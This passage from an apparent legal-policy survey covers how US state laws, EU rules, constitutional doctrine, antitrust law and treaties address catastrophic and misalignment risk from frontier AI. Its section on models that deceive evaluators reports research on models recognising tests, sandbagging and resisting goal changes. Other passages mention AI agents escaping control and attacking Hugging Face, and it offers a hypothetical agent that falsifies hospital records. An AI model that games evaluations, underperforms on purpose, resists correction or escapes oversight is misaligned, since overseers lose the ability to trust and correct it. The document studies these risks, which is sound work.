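The American laws deal with misalignment mainly by requiring large developers to publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and responds to catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The company chooses its own limits and precautions, and the state can fine it for violating the framework.

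In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework promised extra protection against misalignment for models with high cyber capabilities, and the group said the company had not provided it. OpenAI replied that the promise applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that this model could not. The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's framework rather than how much protection the public needed.

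Under California's SB 53, a company can change the promises in its own policies if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is weaker than SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to be able to shut a model down completely, regardless of their own policies.

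### Models that never leave the company

O'Keefe, Maas and Tay asked how the law should deal with models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The American states have partly addressed this by including a developer's own "development, storage, use" of a model in their definition of catastrophic risk. They also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

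The public can't read these summaries because all three states exempt them from freedom of information laws. There are good security reasons for this. But a company has to publish a report on an individual model only when it makes that model available to outsiders, so it could use a dangerous model internally for a year without publishing anything specific about it.

The position in Europe is less certain. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those used for research or development before they reach it. Yet the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that when a company builds a model into its own product, an exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The duty to reduce risks, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for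 Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also includes risks from "the development" of a model.

These rules are consistent if a company eventually sells the model, because it then has to consider what could go wrong during training as well as afterwards. They probably don't cover a research model that the company never sells. If the company used that model to run a service for European customers, the Commission would have a much better argument that the rules apply. China's 2023 rules on generative AI leave a similar gap because, as Arbel and colleagues note, they cover services to the public but not research or internal use.

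### Who checks?

In Europe, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says that providers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, so the office should know which models to monitor. The code of practice also asks signatories to use independent evaluators, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

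California has no comparable inspector. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 53*, records that, to satisfy opponents, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

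California law protects whistleblowers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, a group that might include the on-call staff who handled OpenAI's alarm on June 27. A company can't punish such an employee for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, update anyone who files a report each month on its investigation, and show the reports to its directors every quarter.

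MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's final RAISE Act does not require audits or protect whistleblowers. It does create an office, funded by large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and demand more information.

In both New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before building or operating a frontier model. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state doesn't decide whether the model is safe enough to exist, as it would under the licence that Arbel and colleagues want.

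Illinois has the strongest checks of the three. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the state's law as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have access to experts in frontier model safety, and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result.

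The auditor checks whether a developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. Suppose one developer promises to keep hacking agents off the internet but once leaves a connection open. Another promises only to consider keeping them off, considers it, and decides against it. The auditor would report a failure by the first developer and perhaps none by the second, even though the first was safer. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less. The auditor's report on internal controls and comparisons between published frameworks may reveal some of this, but neither sets a minimum standard.

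Victims can't sue for violations of the New York or Illinois acts, though both leave other legal claims intact. A published framework could help a plaintiff in a negligence case by showing which precautions the developer thought reasonable. The RAISE Act may also help defendants, since it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. California's AB 316, by contrast, prevents a developer from arguing in its defense that its system acted autonomously.

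New York and Illinois could not impose penalties under their laws before 2027. California's SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the facts behind the attorney general's claim that OpenAI misled the public might also support a fine under that law. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### Does the Constitution protect what a model produces?

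American legislatures also have to respect the First Amendment. If it protects AI outputs as speech, a law that bans outputs that explain how to make a deadly virus would restrict speech based on its content. Courts usually uphold such laws only if the government has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the First Amendment doesn't protect AI outputs, because nobody with speech rights is communicating through them. The model has no such rights. Its developer builds a system that can produce almost any text, but doesn't choose the particular answer and usually never sees it. A user who asks a question isn't expressing the answer either. If she then publishes it as her own view, she is speaking and has the same constitutional protection as any other author.

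Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had taken the opposite view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). Their argument relies partly on developers, who shape what a model is likely to say, but also on users, who have a right to receive information and use AI to create their own speech. The Supreme Court gave some support to readers' rights in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights.

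The two sides disagree mainly about whether readers can have a right to words that no protected speaker chose, and that question remains open. In the 2025 Character.AI case, the judge declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' rights.

Whether Salib is right may matter less for catastrophic risk. Preventing mass death is about as compelling a reason as a government can have, so a narrow ban on instructions for biological weapons might be upheld even if he is wrong, though a broad rule against "dangerous" answers probably would not be. Rules about how a developer tests or contains a model, which include most of the rules that would have helped Hugging Face, restrict conduct more than speech.

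SB 53 and its successors are more vulnerable to a different First Amendment argument because they force companies to publish documents. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on disputed subjects. A developer could argue that AI disclosure laws likewise make it reveal its opinion about which AI risks are serious. The state could reply that a safety procedure is a fact about a company's operations, which seems a better description of most of what a framework contains.

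### May one state regulate a model that everyone uses?

The U.S. Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. The 2024 agenda on law and AI safety includes the question of whether it would prevent states from passing good AI laws.

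A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so California's rules affect the models people use in Texas. Pork producers challenged a California law on similar grounds. The law banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and most of the affected farms were outside California. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2023, holding that a state law isn't invalid merely because it affects business in other states, as long as it treats local and outside firms alike.

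SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law, because publishing a safety framework costs a large AI company much less than rebuilding barns costs a farmer. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53, unlike New York's RAISE Act, doesn't expressly limit its geographic reach. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which MultiState thinks may help it survive a challenge.

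Congress could settle the matter by pre-empting state laws, either replacing them with a federal rule or forbidding them. Kevin Frazier, one of the agenda's eight authors, and Adam Thierer have argued for federal pre-emption, saying that a patchwork of state rules would burden a national market. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The debate was still going on when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

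That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law.

The states have prepared for federal rules. SB 53 expressly gives way where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. All three states also let developers satisfy some or all of their duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires independent audits. If Congress copied SB 53 and pre-empted the other state laws, as Americans for Responsible Innovation feared, Illinois's audit requirement would be lost.

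The same template excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. These laws therefore offer little protection against O'Keefe and colleagues' most alarming example, a president with obedient AI agents, unless what the agents do is already unlawful. A state could hardly regulate the federal government in any case.

### Could rival laboratories agree to pause?

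A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to train can stop on its own, but it may hesitate because a less careful rival would take its customers. Several developers might therefore want to stop together. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to produce less is a classic example.

| What the laboratories do | Likely position under American antitrust law |
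|---|---|
| One pauses without consulting the others | Lawful |
| They share findings about dangerous behaviour | Usually lawful, if they don't also share prices or commercial plans |
| They jointly ask Congress for a compulsory pause | Generally protected, because companies may petition the government |
| They agree to train no larger models for six months | Open to challenge as a limit on output |
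| They all stop because a federal statute orders it | Lawful |

Good motives may not make the fourth arrangement lawful. In the 1970s an association of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry can't justify an agreement by saying that competition itself is dangerous. An AI laboratory would be making much the same argument if it defended a pause by saying that the race between companies is dangerous.

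A narrower agreement would have a better chance. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model shows dangerous capabilities in a test, its developer and others doing similar work should pause that work until they have adequate safeguards. They recognise that antitrust law may be an obstacle. The developers could describe the scheme as a product safety standard. Courts usually judge such standards by their effects on competition, and a federal statute already gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting. A pause that ended when a company passed a published safety test would look more like a standard than one that ended on an agreed date.

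In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield also conclude, cautiously, that companies can cooperate on safety under European law if they design the arrangement with competition law in mind. EU law can excuse an agreement that improves products and passes a fair share of the benefit to consumers, but the companies have to prove that it does both.

The Justice Department could reassure developers by announcing that it doesn't intend to sue, but state governments and injured customers could still sue for three times their losses. A safer route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence to antitrust claims. Someone would have to show that a pause served national defence, and a president who saw AI mainly as a contest with China might not want to make that case.

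On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

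The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could treat the statement as deceptive. A company that wrote the commitments into its SB 53 framework would also have to keep them or risk a fine. Otherwise, a company could quietly do less than it had promised without breaking the law, as long as it made no false claims. The accord also gives no antitrust immunity, so it wouldn't protect the six companies if they later agreed to a pause.

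### Soft law and treaties

A pause in one country would have limited value if laboratories elsewhere continued. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that governments may race for the military and economic advantages of AI, but they argue that countries have avoided such races before, for instance by agreeing to protect the ozone layer. They propose several kinds of international governance, most of which don't require a new treaty.

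One option is a registry of developers and infrastructure providers. ClinicalTrials.gov, run by a US government library, lists roughly 454,000 medical studies from more than 200 countries. It became international partly because leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register their studies. An AI registry could also start in one country. It could be closed to the public, and this confidentiality would be important if it recorded attempts by models to copy themselves or deceive their developers.

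Shared technical assessments are another option. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes safety assessments of genetically modified crops. Regulators worldwide read them, yet national rules on the crops still differ greatly. Arbel and colleagues conclude that shared information may be necessary for common rules but doesn't guarantee them.

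Soft law consists of standards that don't bind anyone directly. Doctors adopted the Declaration of Helsinki on medical experiments in 1964, and it gained force because national laws incorporated it and journals refused research that ignored it. Many such documents already exist for AI, including principles from the OECD and a recommendation adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO. Critics find most of them too general to apply. The developers who most need restraint are also the least likely to comply voluntarily, although governments and insurers could make compliance a condition of their contracts.

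Arbel and colleagues suggest that binding treaties start with procedures that are easy to accept, such as registering operators and auditing training runs, and add limits later. They describe two models for an international AI body: the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An AI body like the IAEA could test systems and restrict their use.

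They also explain why the nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. IAEA inspectors look for physical material, and software is easier to hide than uranium. The inspectors deal with governments, but companies lead AI development. The IAEA also had decades to improve its methods, while AI may change faster than a treaty can.

One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It commits countries to protect privacy, transparency and safety through their own laws. Because it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and has no international inspectors, it would offer only weak protection against an AI system that escaped its developer's control.

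### What does a country already owe its neighbours?

Even without a new treaty, international law limits what a country may allow on its territory. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the American border, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

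Lawyers call the resulting duty due diligence. A country must make a serious effort to prevent significant harm across its border, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no harm will occur. Under draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the country should require permission before a hazardous activity begins, have someone assess the risk, and warn other countries that might be harmed.

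For frontier AI, this would come close to the licensing that Arbel and colleagues want. A government would have to know which laboratories on its territory were running dangerous tests, make sure someone had assessed the danger to foreigners, and share warnings. American authorities could cite SB 53 as evidence of diligence, but that defence would be harder to make if Congress abolished the state laws without replacing them.

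The 2001 articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", which would include a released virus but perhaps not stolen data. Whether states must prevent harmful cyber operations from their territory is also disputed. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias argue in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021) that several existing duties together already require this, but some governments are less sure. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a specific duty of this kind existed for cyberspace.

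Enforcement is also difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the countries involved accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China does so in general. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and shut down Australian hospitals, Australia would probably have a good legal argument but no court that could hear it. It would have to rely on diplomacy or lawful countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations to the United States.

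### How could anyone verify an agreement?

Countries are unlikely to limit their own AI laboratories if they can't tell whether a rival has done the same. Most verification proposals start with computing power, because very large training runs need a lot of equipment. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer would need about 30,000 such chips running for more than three months to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could look for the buildings, the electricity supply and the chip purchases.

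In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes a system for checking whether countries follow rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would later choose some chips and check their snapshots against the developer's record of the training run. Governments could also track where the most advanced chips went, because only a few companies make them. The system would let a country prove that it had followed the rules without handing over its models or data.

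Arbel and colleagues warn that spreading training across many sites, which has already cast doubt on domestic licensing plans, could also help developers evade inspectors. If a developer divided the 30,000 chips among 100 sites, each would have 300 and look like an ordinary small data centre. Tracking chips from the factory would still help, but can't easily account for the many chips companies have already bought.

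The larger limitation is that inspectors would measure computing power, not alignment. They could confirm that a country had trained no model above an agreed size, but not that the permitted models had harmless goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might have passed any such inspection. This kind of verification therefore suits a treaty that bans or delays the largest models better than one that requires countries to make their models safe.

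The United States and China have begun more modestly, with talks. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced regular talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

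Such a channel could be useful even though it doesn't limit what either country builds, for example if an escaped agent attacked Chinese computers and officials in Beijing had to decide within hours whether the American government had ordered the attack. Nuclear law offers an encouraging precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries including the Soviet Union and the United States adopted a convention that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. An equivalent for AI would need to define a reportable incident, and the American states' definition might not even cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

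## How does the legal literature differ from the technical literature?

When an AI system escapes its developer's control, a computer scientist wants to know why it behaved that way, and a lawyer wants to know who should have prevented it. Their papers on alignment tend to differ on five points:

| Point | Technical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| What is to be aligned | A system: Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one agent with one reward | A company and its market: Weil's damages are meant to change what developers decide to build |
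| With whom | Whoever specifies the goal: Weimer and his co-authors wanted GenProg to produce working programs | Society: Arbel and colleagues include people who neither build nor use the system |
| What counts as evidence | Experiments: Lichkovski and Ibrahim scored the commands that agents issued | Doctrine, analogy and history: Trout draws on sixty years of nuclear insurance |
| What counts as success | The system behaves reliably: Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests can establish this for some agents | Someone has a reason to prevent harm and must answer for it: Diamantis wants companies to answer for their algorithms |
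| What happens after a failure | Researchers find the cause and change the system, as Lehman and colleagues describe | A court decides who pays, as Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey explain |

Some technical research also considers society's interests. Kolt and colleagues list projects that collect values from varied groups of people or from public deliberation. But most current training still steers a system towards rules its developer wrote or towards what individual users prefer.

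Weil gave AXRP an example that shows the difference between aligning a model and aligning a company. He imagines that OpenAI trains a GPT-6 and tests suggest it is dangerous and misaligned. The company could train away the failure the tests found, which would be cheap but would almost certainly leave the underlying problem. It could go back to an earlier version and retrain, at a higher cost, or wait until researchers had better tools. A technical researcher would ask which option works, while Weil asks which one the company would choose. He wants the threat of damages to help its more cautious employees win the argument. Both questions matter because an effective remedy has to exist and the company has to use it.

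### A model that deceives its evaluators

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) examine what a safety test score can show when a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. They subtract the rate of a behaviour under conditions like ordinary use from its rate under test-like conditions. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety claim is that it schemes at most 10% of the time in use. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, so the claim is false even though the model appeared to pass.

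They also prove that an average score can't reveal the problem. One model might behave perfectly in every test-like setting and badly in every ordinary one, while another behaves well half the time in both. An evaluator who mixed the two settings equally and reported only the average would score both models at 50%.

There is evidence that models recognise when they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

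It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Yet suspicion did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but then carried out the hazardous task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other mixed results. In one study, adding or removing remarks about tests in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another study, of publicly downloadable models, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers.

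A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can also mislead, because a model might deliberately do badly so that its developer will release it. Researchers call this sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rational agent would sandbag in a simplified setting where its test scores affect its survival. The paper also constructs a statistical test that uses a series of scores to distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability. The proof concerns an idealised agent, so it doesn't show how often real models sandbag.

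A lawyer would start with someone who relied on the test. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent because the developer says it passed a safety evaluation. The agent had recognised the evaluation, and once installed it falsifies records to meet a target, which injures a patient. Kolt thinks the legal duty of agents to act honestly is highly relevant to such systems. Some earlier scholars described an AI agent as a machine that simply responds to its programming, and he considers this out of date because agents can now withhold information strategically. But the agent has no money, so most of the lawyer's questions would be about the developer:

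- Was its statement to the hospital false, or true but misleading?
- Did it know that the model could recognise tests, or should it have known?
- Would a reasonable developer have tested the model under more realistic conditions?
- Did the hospital rely on the statement, and would the patient have been safe otherwise?
- Does the sales contract limit what the hospital can recover?

Technical research affects the second and third questions most. Once researchers have published evidence that models recognise when they are being tested, a developer will find it harder to say that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Similarly, many lawyers who filed court documents citing cases invented by an AI system said they had not known this was possible. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that such inventions are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch,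 which weakens that excuse.

The two fields also handle uncertainty differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues have a category for safety claims that nobody can yet assess, where a researcher can leave a claim until better evidence arrives. A court has to decide the case on the evidence it has, and if that evidence is evenly balanced, the plaintiff loses. Uncertainty about the model would therefore usually help its developer.

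### What each side borrows

Computer scientists borrow legal ideas, sometimes to good effect. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) takes its title from vehicle emissions law. The defeat device in Volkswagen's diesel cars was software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Ferrara says an AI system contains a defeat device if something distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the system changes its behaviour in response without anyone declaring it, and the change improves its result by the test's stated standard. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers behaviour a model learned in training as well as software an engineer installed. A court could apply it without deciding what the model intended, an advantage it shares with Ayres and Balkin's objective standards.

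Ferrara goes too far when he writes that adopting the term "defeat device" imports an established system of enforcement, including strict liability. Car makers have these duties because legislation requires them to get approval for a vehicle before selling it. Frontier models need no such approval, and calling their behaviour a defeat device doesn't create a duty.

The legal term is also less clear-cut than he suggests. He describes a component that detects test conditions, but the EU's definition also covers devices that respond to temperature or speed without identifying a test. The EU's ban also has exceptions, such as for protecting the engine from damage. Litigants argued for years about software that weakened emission controls in cool weather. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that the software was a defeat device and read the engine exception narrowly.

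*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) simplifies the law further, describing the EU AI Act as prohibiting the deployment of deceptive AI systems, with an exemption for research. The ban in Article 5 is much narrower. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A model that hid its hacking ability from evaluators might not fall under the ban, though its developer could still have duties under other parts of the Act.

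Legal scholars can err by treating a recent experiment as settled. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein write that existing AI systems "already actively resist" attempts to change their goals. The footnote cites an essay by Salib and two unpublished manuscripts, both of which tested models from 2024. The experiments may well be sound, and many important AI results first appear as preprints, before peer review. But the article reached print in 2026, when those models were no longer the most capable ones. Newer models might resist less, or might be better at hiding it, so the older results can't be assumed to apply to them.

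### Two years to print

Salib and Goldstein posted their article online in August 2024, and the *Virginia Law Review* printed it in June 2026, 22 months later. They kept revising it in the meantime. Its footnotes cite the two manuscripts on resistance, from December 2024 and January 2025, and models released in 2026. However, the article still cites the 2023 edition of the survey of AI researchers, and AI Impacts published the next edition three months after the article was printed. Weil's main article is taking even longer. He discussed a draft on AXRP in April 2024, and Salib and Goldstein list it, under a new title, as forthcoming in 2027.

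Part of the delay comes from the way American law reviews work. Law students choose and edit the articles. Authors usually send a manuscript to many reviews at once and use an offer from one to get a quicker decision from a more prestigious one. The students then spend months checking that each cited source exists and supports the sentence it is attached to. They rarely have the training to judge whether a machine learning experiment was well designed, though some reviews ask professors for advice.

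In peer review, authors normally submit a manuscript to one journal or conference at a time. The editors send it to researchers in the same field, who usually remain anonymous. These reviewers look for flaws in the method and may ask for more experiments, but they seldom check every citation.

Student editors and expert reviewers catch different mistakes. A student editor could confirm that the 2023 survey contains the 19% figure that Salib and Goldstein cite, but a statistician would be more likely to notice that the figure is a mean and that a typical researcher gave a lower one.

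Peer review does not guarantee quality either. In 2014 the organisers of the AI conference now called NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Readers in both fields also use drafts long before publication. The 22-month delay therefore did little to keep Salib and Goldstein's argument from other scholars, but made it harder to tell which version of the argument and evidence they were answering.

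### Would a court admit the evidence?

Weil's formula for punitive damages requires an estimate of catastrophic risk. He expects rival experts to give the jury different estimates, but a judge must first decide whether the jury may hear their testimony.

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had left these requirements for the jury to weigh. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has stated expressly that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets them. State courts, which hear many tort cases, have their own rules.

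A federal judge applied these standards to AI risk in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. Musk's expert was Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose textbook Scherer used. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him testify that AI is a powerful technology with substantial risks, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, which he did not adopt as his own, and an expert may not simply repeat what others have said. She also found that the risk of unfair prejudice from unsupported probabilities substantially outweighed their value as evidence.

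The ruling has limited reach because the case wasn't about catastrophe. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026), and the jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Under Weil's rule, the probability of catastrophe would be central, so a judge could hardly exclude the whole subject as prejudicial. But an expert would still need their own estimate and a reliable method for reaching it. Quoting a survey's median answer would probably not be enough.

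Current evaluations supply only some of what lawyers need. Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that a claim about what a model can do holds even if the model recognised the test. A model that broke into a server during a test can break into servers, and a negligence plaintiff could use that result to show that the developer had been warned. But Weil's formula and an insurer's premium depend on how likely the model is to do so in use, which a test score alone doesn't establish. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 openly available models, adds that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured.

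Some evidence will also come from AI systems. METR used AI agents to read the records of the attack on Hugging Face. If an expert witness relied on such an analysis, Rule 702 would apply. Furman writes that it isn't clear the rule would apply if a party offered the output without an expert. His committee has drafted a Rule 707, which would impose Rule 702's four requirements on such output and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In May 2026 the committee held the draft back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule is now more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

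Regulators also need evidence they can defend. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), a study of regulators' views on software that detects deceptive website design, concludes that opaque AI tools can help officials explore but shouldn't be used to collect evidence. An official who used one AI system to detect deception by another would have the same difficulty defending the evidence.

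### Joint work

Weil had known about AI risk for over a decade but thought of it as a technical problem. In 2023 he joined a summer fellowship on intelligent behaviour, where he was the only lawyer and an AI researcher, Alan Chan, helped him with the technical side. He now asks technical researchers to develop tests for setting insurance requirements and to estimate how far preventing a particular accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

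Cary Coglianese, a law professor, had brought similar requests to an AI conference that February. In *AI Safety and Accountability*, Coglianese (2023) asked whether researchers could develop standard methods for measuring AI risks, and whether anyone could put a monetary value on them. He also asked whether developers should have to prove a system safe before releasing it, or the government should have to prove it unsafe before removing it. Technical researchers can help measure the risks, but deciding who should bear the burden of proof is a political choice.

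Kolt and colleagues' survey of legal alignment has 17 authors, including lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers. It includes a glossary of legal terms for readers from other fields. It was reviewed on OpenReview, a website widely used for machine learning papers, rather than by a student-edited law review.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that New York's courts expect lawyers to understand and check their AI tools, though there is little evidence about what those tools can do. Courts rely on policies and human review instead. The exception is eDiscovery, software that searches huge collections of files for documents that the parties to a lawsuit must exchange. Lawyers and computer scientists produced good evidence about it by testing it together for years. Lawyers could say which documents were relevant, and researchers could count how many of those the software missed. Tests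 of catastrophic risk are harder to build this way because nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes against which to check the estimates.
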